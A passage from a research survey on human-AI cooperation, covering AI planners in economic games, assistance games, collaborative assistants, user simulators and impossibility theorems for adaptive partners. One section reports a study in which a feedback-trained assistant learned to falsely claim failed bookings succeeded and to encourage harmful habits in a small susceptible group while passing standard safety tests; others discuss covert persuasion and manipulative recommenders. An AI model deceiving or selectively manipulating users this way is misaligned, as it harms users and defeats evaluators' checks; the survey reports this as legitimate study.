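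The trained agent's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Human players tried it and a rival rule, then voted between the two. The agent's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no clear advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when the poorer players received only 2 coins, winning 47.4% of the votes in that case.

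Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour each to divide the fund, and paid them £2 per vote. The AI's rule won 62.4% of new players' votes against these human referees. Players were not told whether a person or an AI was dividing the money, and the researchers acknowledge that some might have preferred a human if they had known.

### Keeping a shared resource from running out

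The fund in that game starts from zero in every round. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the amount players return in one round determines how much is available in the next. A planner divides a pool of up to 200 units among four players. Each player keeps some of her share and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool can stay full forever if everyone keeps 29% of their share, but each player gains in the short run by keeping more.

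The hand-written rules for comparison give player $i$

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

where $R_t$ is the size of the pool and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player returned in the last round. With $w = 1$, everyone gets the same, so free riders lose nothing relative to the others. With $w = 0$, shares are proportional to what people returned. A player who returns nothing once then receives nothing, which leaves her with nothing to return in later rounds.

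The researchers trained an RL planner with cloned players to maximize the total amount that players kept over 40 rounds. They then tested each rule on 40 real groups:

| Rule | Pool lasted with at least one active player | Pool lasted with all four active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ($w = 1$) | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed ($w = 0.5$) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional ($w = 0$) | 60% | 0% |
| RL planner | 65% | about 36% |

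The planner only slightly outperformed the best simple rule in each column, but it did well in both. It produced about 150% more for the players than the proportional rule, with less inequality. It cut off people who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

Again, a simple rule worked about as well. The researchers set $w = (R/200)^{22}$, which is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and almost zero at 150. Real groups earned about as much under this rule as under the RL planner, and the earnings were shared more equally. People also found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. But the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked and told people only the RL planner's goal, which may account for some of the preference.

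### How well simulated people predicted real ones

McKee and colleagues fitted their simulated players only to groups without the trained planner. The planner still worked with real groups, so the simulation was good enough to find a useful policy. This doesn't show that the simulation would have predicted the 77.7% cooperation rate.

In the 2022 voting study, Koster and colleagues also tested a second agent, trained with simulated players that learned to maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. This kind of training is a form of MARL. The second agent gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The richer human players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the first agent, which was trained with clones of human players. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two agents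 were about equally popular.

The strongest evidence comes from the shared pool. Koster and colleagues compared simulated and real games on total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. The results overlapped closely, even with the trained planner. However, 234 of the 537 games used to fit the clones came from groups playing with an early version of an RL planner, so the clones had already learned from people's reactions to a similar system. In a harder test, the clones correctly predicted that the simple rule with the exponent of 22 would do about as well as the RL planner, although none of their training games used that rule. These results are for whole games, and clones could match them without accurately predicting each person's choices.

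The researchers then fitted new clones to 990 games, including games with the trained planner, and used these clones to train a second planner. The recordings of these games therefore partly reflect the first planner's influence. The second planner earned significantly more than the simple rule ($p < 0.05$), but again with more inequality. Carroll and colleagues had proposed this kind of retraining for Overcooked in 2019. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar methods for designing auctions and taxes.

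Language models may be easier to use as simulated people because they need no fitting, but small ones can cooperate far more than people do. Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. When partners kept changing, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. A planner trained with such models could easily overestimate how much real people would cooperate. Larger models may be more accurate.

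Some recent studies use groups made up only of language models. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has ten of them play a public-goods game, in which contributions benefit the group but lower the contributor's own payoff, and varies the share of "anchor" agents. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), models cooperated more when their instructions emphasized benefits to society. Rewording a prompt changes the models directly, so this result is weak evidence of how an AI member would affect people.

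### One AI member, or only the possibility of AI

An agent that can't choose the links or divide the money may have much less influence. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public-goods game. The bot contributed everything, nothing, or the group's previous average, and the researchers labelled it as either a person or an AI. Neither the label nor the bot's strategy significantly affected contributions among the 236 participants. Any average effect of the label was probably smaller than about 4 tokens out of 100.

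People saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. The bots in the coloring task had more influence when their neighbors could see every move. Having two human teammates may also have made the label matter less. Mutzner and colleagues cite work by Makovi and others that found a machine penalty when people believed all their partners were machines.

AI can also affect a group without joining it. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people played two one-round games in groups of four without using AI. The researchers told 81 of them that nobody in their group could use it, and told another 80 that some of the others might use it.

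In the public-goods game, average contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI (7.39 tokens out of 20) than when nobody could (9.53). In the *weakest-link game*, each person chose how many of 20 hours to give to a joint project, whose return depended on the lowest number anyone chose. Each person earned 32 coins if everyone gave 20 hours, but those who gave 20 earned nothing if one person gave none. Average effort fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted a rise because they thought AI would help people see the benefit of high effort.

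People had good reason to be unsure what AI would recommend, because different models gave different advice. The researchers asked each model for advice on the weakest-link game 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours 95 times. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI, and expected them to put in less effort in the weakest-link game.

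The evidence that contributions fell is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably not have been significant at the usual threshold. Both games lasted only one round, so people had no chance to learn that the others were cooperating after all.

### Who sets the goal, and what happens when the agent leaves

The researchers chose what each planner would maximize. McKee and colleagues rewarded theirs for players' earnings and for the quality of its recommendations. The shared-pool planner maximized total earnings, which helps explain why people earned more under its second version than under the simple rule but were less equal. Voting gives players some say, but a majority can vote for a rule that hurts everyone else. In their 2022 paper, Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. They also present their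 method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, and reject letting AI govern.

McKee and colleagues let players refuse any recommendation, and they suggest that future systems could let people opt out altogether. Being able to refuse or opt out is more useful if people know what the planner is for. Its strategy depends on keeping defectors close to cooperators, even though the defectors earn more, and some cooperators might object if they knew.

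Cooperation can last as people get used to a planner. Koster and colleagues had 40 groups play three shared-pool games in a row with their second planner. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third, but fell in groups under the proportional rule. However, the planner was in place throughout, as were the planners in the other two studies.

A group might keep cooperating after its planner leaves, because people would keep their links and might have learned to trust one another. But cooperation fell sharply in McKee and colleagues' groups whose links never changed. Mutzner and colleagues had people play a single prisoner's dilemma after their group game, and cooperation was similar whether the group's bot had been labeled a person or an AI. However, the bot had not measurably changed what people contributed in the group game, so there was little effect that could have lasted.

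## AI assistants and the people who instruct and rate them

The planners in the group experiments pursued goals that researchers had chosen. An AI assistant is supposed to pursue its user's goal, which it has to work out from what the user says and does. Users notice how the assistant interprets them and change how they ask.

### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game, which later researchers call an *assistance game*. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The game is the tuple

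$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$, transition function $T$ and discount $\gamma$ work as in the earlier games, and $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions available to the person and the robot. The game adds $\Theta$, the set of goals the person might have. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on her actual goal $\theta$, which only she can see. The robot knows only $P_0$, the probability of each starting state and goal.

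In the paper's example, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes either two items of the same kind or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It initially treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each.

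Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If nobody were watching, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 but avoids misleading the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she should do this whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). Someone working alone would have a reason to make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

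Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh and colleagues used to estimate a driver's rewards, normally assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. That assumption can fail once people know about the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will choose demonstrations that teach the robot quickly over ones that bring the most immediate reward. They also simulated a person guiding a robot around a map with two rewarding areas. The simulated person went straight to the better area and stayed there when ignoring the robot's learning, but visited both areas when teaching. The robot learned more from the second route, even though it interpreted both routes as ordinary behavior.

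The best pair of policies for the game requires the person and the robot to agree beforehand on what each action will mean, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Without that agreement, they face the same problem as strangers playing Hanabi. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. In the paper's larger games, the simulated person again taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

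### An assistant that helps build a house

Early assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on the block-building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks. The pair gains a point for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses one for each that takes it further away.

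The researchers trained the assistant with a fixed human model, which turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. A standard RL method still learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from working and do the work itself. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible futures.

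The human model came from only 18 recorded games by five people, who built alone in half of the games and with an experienced player's help in the other half. It combined a clone of this play with a search for rewarding actions, because the clone by itself built much more slowly than people do. A clone trained on solo games was slightly better at predicting solo play, and one trained on assisted games was slightly better at predicting assisted play, which suggests that people build somewhat differently when they have a helper. With the chosen human model, the trained assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the model's own actions from 245 to 179.

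In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

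Participants liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the other wrong ones. A person who noticed this could save effort by correcting a single block and waiting. But each person built only one house with AssistanceZero, too little to show whether people would learn to work this way. The human model couldn't have learned to do so, because the recorded players had never worked with this assistant.

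### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers usually train language-model assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that rewarding one reply at a time encourages a model to answer immediately, even when the request is unclear. They instead reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes:

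$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t_{j+1:K} \mid g)\right]$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including reply $m_j$, $t_{j+1:K}$ is one way it might continue, and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R^*$ is a measure of how well the final result meets the goal, plus a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in the continuations, which run only a few turns ahead to save computation.

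In one case, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes it immediately, but the function also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks which splitting tool the user prefers. A judge that sees only these two replies rates the untrained model's higher because it looks more complete. When the reward includes the next two turns, the question scores much higher because the user's answer leads to correct code, a delayed benefit like that of leading in the A/B game.

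*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives each turn its own reward. In a math-tutoring conversation, the method consistently ranked the first reply highest, which reflects the value of clearing up ambiguity early.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model with an instruction to ask questions. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the untrained model and took 10.4% less time. The model instructed to ask questions often asked unnecessary ones, and people took longer with it than with either of the others. CollabLLM sometimes asks unnecessary questions too. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the untrained model.

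### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A language model playing a user tends to be more cooperative and better organized than real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by comparing assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on what people had typed in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Like real people, this second simulator was sometimes vague or withheld information.

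In the test, 283 people chose between two assistants' replies at each turn of a writing task.

| Assistant | Compared with | Share of choices it won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user | Untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the WildChat user | Untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the WildChat user | Trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing user therefore made no detectable difference to people, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the WildChat simulator, while the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator scored 82.5. Self-play agents in Overcooked had failed in the same way. Using a larger model as the role-playing user didn't significantly help either, whereas using a larger WildChat simulator did.

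These results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' findings, in which an assistant also trained with a role-playing user did better with people. The studies used different models and rewards. Suh and colleagues also showed people competing replies side by side, while Wu and colleagues gave each person one assistant for the whole conversation. Role-played users may therefore be good enough for some purposes, but an assistant's score with them is poor evidence of how well it will do with people.

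Both kinds of simulator read the conversation so far, so they can react to what the assistant has just done, but they don't learn from one conversation to the next. A real user who learns that an assistant always asks about tone may state the tone in her next request, and the question then wastes her time. Neither human study followed people long enough to see whether they adapt in this way.

The WildChat recordings used for training came from conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so they also reflect how people wrote to those particular models. Suh and colleagues checked for this with a second simulator, trained on later conversations with other assistants. The assistant trained on the older recordings still scored highest, at 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the runner-up. They acknowledge that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining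 it repeatedly, much as Koster and colleagues refitted their simulated players.

### When the person's reactions are the reward

The simulated users above had a goal that the assistant couldn't change. Real people's preferences do change, sometimes because of the AI. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this to the usual model by letting $\theta$, which determines how the person evaluates things, change along with the state:

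$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Their main example is a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose the AI's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings at the time, and doing nothing earns zero. Showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns

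$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

This is better than doing nothing whenever $H$ is more than 2. The calculation has the same form as the one for leading in the A/B game, but in that game the person's payoffs never changed, and she was better off by her original standard. Here the AI gains by changing that standard.

A designer could decide that other ratings should count instead:

| Ratings that count | What the AI does with Bob | Weakness |
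|---|---|---|
| Bob's rating at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing people to make them easier to please |
| His final views, applied to every step | Converts him even if there is only one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| His initial views, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a believer if he started as one, and win him back if he changed his mind |
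| His rating at the present step, with no thought for later ones | Leaves him alone | Would still show clickbait, which pleases people now and costs their trust later |
| Both sets of views, with a rule to act only if neither prefers inaction | Leaves him alone | May rule out most useful help |

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight such objectives and finds that each either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Recommender systems trained on engagement are closest to the first row. Standard RLHF resembles the second, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

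The mathematics also can't determine whether an influence is bad. The same numbers could describe an AI that gets Bob to take up a sport he dislikes at first and later enjoys, which many people would call help. To judge the influence, someone has to decide which of Bob's views should count.

### Models that learned which users to mislead

Bob is invented, but a model can learn this kind of behavior in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to simulate users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then repeatedly trained a small assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn more approval.

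In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a setting modeled on therapy, the assistant learned to encourage habits such as drug use when users would approve.

Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The assistant still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It used background information about each user to tell the groups apart, and it still targeted the susceptible users when this information no longer described them as gullible. Almost all users would have disapproved of such encouragement, so the assistant received the most approval by encouraging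 only the few who would reward it. Agents in Overcooked also learn to tell partners apart because the behavior that brings the most reward depends on the partner.

The obvious safeguards worked only partly:

- The researchers mixed in standard safety-training examples, but this had little effect even when they made up 75% of the data.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead discouraged people from traveling, which is harder to detect.
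- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the assistant that targeted 2% of users. Safety training sometimes improved models' scores on these tests without removing the harmful behavior.

All of this happened in simulation, with users the researchers had set up to reward harmful replies, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. Larger Gemma-2 models also learned harmful behavior, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues also cite work by Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead real human raters about whether answers were correct.

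*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting and compares it with training in which the model has no information about the user's type. In theory, such training optimizes for an average over the types. The model can't limit validation to the users who want it, so if it becomes more likely to approve of people's behavior, the change affects all users.

Real users may also respond in ways that the simulated ones did not. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of user discussions, found that some people who noticed an assistant flattering them stopped talking things over with it and used it only for practical tasks. An assistant that learns from ratings would get less feedback from its most skeptical users, which could make flattery look more popular than it is.

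### How far an assistant moves people's opinions

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence on 3,160 registered US voters. The researchers built a chatbot service and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

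| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a specific policy, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on the broader attitude scale was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.025$).

Covert argument had so little effect partly because people rarely encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks, two thirds of the people assigned to covert persuasion had seen no mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for all users, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was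 only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the effect of open persuasion, because the researchers measured that effect immediately after the conversation. In a separate test on the same service, people were paid to talk to a chatbot about social media. The chatbot shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect of an open conversation may therefore fade without disappearing.

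People who used the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it as much as the other group did during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to argue more openly to have much effect, and that this would be easier to detect and more likely to drive users away.

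The result is reassuring about this kind of instruction, on a topic chosen because people's views on it should be easy to change. It is weaker evidence about the behavior that Williams and colleagues found, because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction. Unlike Dezfouli and colleagues' agents, it never learned from users' reactions which arguments worked on whom. A large effect on a few people can also barely change the average. If covert persuasion moved 2% of users by a full standard deviation and nobody else, the average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, about the size of the study's standard error.

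### Advice about giving money away

Even an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone might change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The experimenters would carry out the winners' decisions. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers did not instruct the AI to argue for any amount.

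| Advice from | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences was significant, although people rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. This is probably because the AI mostly agreed with them. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and almost never challenged people outright.

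The AI seems to have changed more than the people did. When the researchers asked it directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the AI accommodating the user's point of view. The amount people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted their final decision.

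The experiment therefore tests agreeable advice rather than persuasion, so its null result doesn't contradict the large effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. The result also doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because with about 140 to 150 people in each condition, the data are compatible with AI advice reducing donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1.

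## Why no learner can cooperate with every adapting partner

The AI systems described so far assume something about how their partners respond, for example that they have a short memory, use a small set of strategies or are willing to follow. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no AI can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner without such assumptions. This holds even if the partner forgives every mistake and would have cooperated fully with an AI that kept repeating the right action.

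The setting is a game that two players repeat forever. The learner knows the payoffs and sees all past moves, but doesn't know the partner's policy.

### Two partners who never forgive

In their first example, the AI has two actions and the partner has three. The table gives the AI's payoff in each round.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI plays X** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
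| **AI plays Y** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The "X partner" plays X until the AI plays Y, then switches to Safe forever. The "Y partner" plays Y until the AI plays X, then switches to Safe forever. Both follow a form of grim trigger. An AI that knew which partner it had could earn 2 in every round.

An AI that doesn't know which partner it has must guess. The partner's opening move reveals which one it is, but both players move at the same time, so the AI finds out one round too late. If it opens with X with probability $q$, its long-run average is at most $2q + (1-q) = 1+q$ with the X partner and $2(1-q) + q = 2-q$ with the Y partner. Raising one bound lowers the other, and both equal 3/2 at $q = 1/2$, so no policy can earn more than 3/2 with both partners.

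### Two ways to measure regret

A learner's *regret* is the difference between what the best of a set of alternative policies $E$ would have earned and what the learner did earn. *External regret* assumes that the partner would have made the same moves anyway:

$$R^{\text{ext}} = \max_{e \in E} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} \big(G(e, b_n) - G(a_n, b_n)\big)\right]$$

Here $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the AI's and the partner's moves in round $n$, and $G$ is the AI's payoff. *Adaptive regret* instead lets the partner respond to the alternative policy from the first round:

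$$R^{\text{adapt}} = \max_{e \in E} V(e, \phi) - V(\pi, \phi)$$

where $V$ is the AI's long-run average payoff, $\pi$ is its policy and $\phi$ is the partner's.

The two measures can give opposite results. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. Each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because always defecting would have earned 1 per round if the other player had kept cooperating. But a tit-for-tat player would have defected in response, leaving the first defector with only 0.2 in every round after the first.

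External regret can also leave out a real loss. In the A/B game, an AI that always plays B has no external regret, because A would have earned nothing against the person's recorded moves. But in a long game, its adaptive regret is close to 2 points per round. External regret is calculated as if the person would have made the same moves whatever the AI did, and a developer who tests a new policy against recorded human moves makes the same assumption. Only adaptive regret is therefore a suitable measure when the person adapts.

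### How long a trial has to last

Grim-trigger partners are an extreme case, so Loftin and Oliehoek next consider partners who forgive. A *flexible* partner is one whose response to a policy the AI can assess in a bounded time, whatever has happened before. For each alternative policy $e$ and every history $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\bar{G}_s(e,h) - \mu_e|\,\big] \le \frac{c}{s^{r}}$$

where $\bar{G}_s(e,h)$ is the AI's average payoff in a trial of $e$ that starts after $h$ and lasts $s$ rounds, $\mu_e$ is the policy's long-run average payoff, and $c$ and $r$ are constants, with $r$ above 1/4. If $c = 1$ and $r = 1/2$, a trial of 100 rounds gives an estimate that is off by at most 0.1 on average, and 10,000 rounds reduce this to 0.01. The AI can therefore try each policy for long enough and then favor the best. An algorithm by Farias and Megiddo does this, and in the long run it has no adaptive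 regret with flexible partners.

But some ordinary ways of learning are not flexible. A player who uses *fictitious play* counts how often the other player has made each move, then chooses the best reply to those frequencies. Suppose such a partner shares the AI's payoffs in the game above and has seen the AI play X for 1,000 rounds. If the AI switches to Y, the partner keeps playing X as long as the AI's past Xs outnumber its past Ys, so the AI earns nothing for the next 1,000 rounds. The counts are then tied for one round, after which the partner switches to Y and the AI earns 2 per round from then on.

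A 500-round trial of Y would have given an average of 0, although Y's long-run average is 2. That trial would have been long enough if the AI had played X for only ten rounds beforehand, but far too short after a million, so no single trial length works for every history. One later algorithm works when trials need to get longer as the game goes on, but only if the length needed grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds the fourth root is 10, while a trial against fictitious play may need to last more than 10,000 rounds.

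People may learn in roughly this way. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) think it unlikely that most people follow an algorithm that keeps external regret low. They find it more realistic that people build a model of their partner from past behavior and respond to that model.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a broader class of *open-ended* partners, who meet a weaker condition:

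$$V(e, \phi \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for every history } h$$

A partner is open-ended toward a policy $e$ if, once the AI commits to $e$ for good, its long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what it did before. For example, a partner who uses fictitious play and shares the AI's payoffs is open-ended toward an AI that commits to a single action. Open-ended partners always forgive the AI's earlier actions eventually, but there is no limit on how long they can take.

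### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem uses a game in which each player has $N$ actions, with $N$ at least 3. The AI earns 1 if the two players match and 0 if they don't, and each alternative policy repeats one action forever. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with whom

$$R^{\text{adapt}} \ge \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2$$

where $\delta$ can be any positive number below $(N-2)/N$, however small. With ten actions, the bound is almost 0.32 per round, and with 100 it is about 0.48. It approaches 1/2 as $N$ grows.

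To prove this, Loftin and Oliehoek design the partner around the AI's algorithm. They first work out how the AI would behave with a partner who moves at random. With such a partner, every action earns $1/N$ on average.

Suppose the algorithm always settles on one action eventually. With the random partner, there must be some round by which it has almost certainly settled. There must also be an action, say 7, that it settles on with probability at most $1/N$. The designed partner plays at random until that round. From then on, it plays 7 whenever the AI has just played 7, and otherwise continues at random. If the AI has settled on action 3, it observes exactly what it would with a random partner, so it never learns that playing 7 would earn 1 per round. With ten actions, its average regret is close to 0.8 or higher.

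An algorithm that never stops switching would eventually try action 7, but a different partner can defeat it. Each time the AI switches to a new action, this partner predicts how long the AI will stay with it, plays at random for that long, and then starts to match. The AI could earn 1 per round by staying with any action, but it nearly always switches before the matching starts. The partner makes each prediction more cautious than the last, so the chance of ever being wrong stays small. With ten actions, the AI's regret is close to 0.9 or higher.

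The AI could also decide at random whether to settle. A higher chance of settling increases its loss with the partner who hides action 7, while a higher chance of continuing to switch increases its loss with the partner who outwaits it. Even with the best balance between the two, its regret is at least the amount in the theorem. The same bound applies even if the AI's early mistakes are excused by comparing it with what a policy could earn after the worst possible start.

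The paper leaves open whether some computer program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is also a program. This is because, if an algorithm might or might not settle, the partner may need to make predictions that no program can make.

### The worst-case partner and real people

Every learner fails with some partner, but it may never meet that partner. The partner in the proof knows the AI's full algorithm and uses this knowledge to withhold cooperation until just after the AI gives up. The proof does not involve the partner's own payoffs. Someone who wants to cook and serve soup with the AI has no reason to behave this way, and could hardly predict the AI well enough to do it.

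A person might accidentally come closer to being a partner that a learner can't cooperate with, for example if she took longer to trust an assistant again after each change in its behavior. If the developers kept updating the assistant, they might never learn how well any version works once people are used to it.

Partners who never forgive are easier to imagine. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical team lead who spends weeks teaching an assistant how to communicate with her colleagues. The assistant keeps sending terse messages and assigning work unfairly, so she abandons it altogether. They also point out that when an interaction has a fixed length, mistakes can have the same effect with a forgiving partner, because time may run out before cooperation recovers. The theorem's standard is more lenient in this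 respect, because a delay that eventually ends does not affect a long-run average.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when it is rational to do so, and offer two versions of this assumption. In the first, the partner chooses the simplest of the policies that earn the most, given its beliefs about the AI. A partner who was sure that the AI would always play X would gain nothing from being ready to punish Y, so the assumption rules out grim trigger in that case. A partner who thought the AI equally likely to always play X or always play Y would still have good reason to adapt. The second version limits how many levels deep the partner reasons about the AI, much like the ordered levels in NestRL. They leave the search for algorithms with guarantees under these assumptions to future work.

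### Guarantees when the partner's memory is limited

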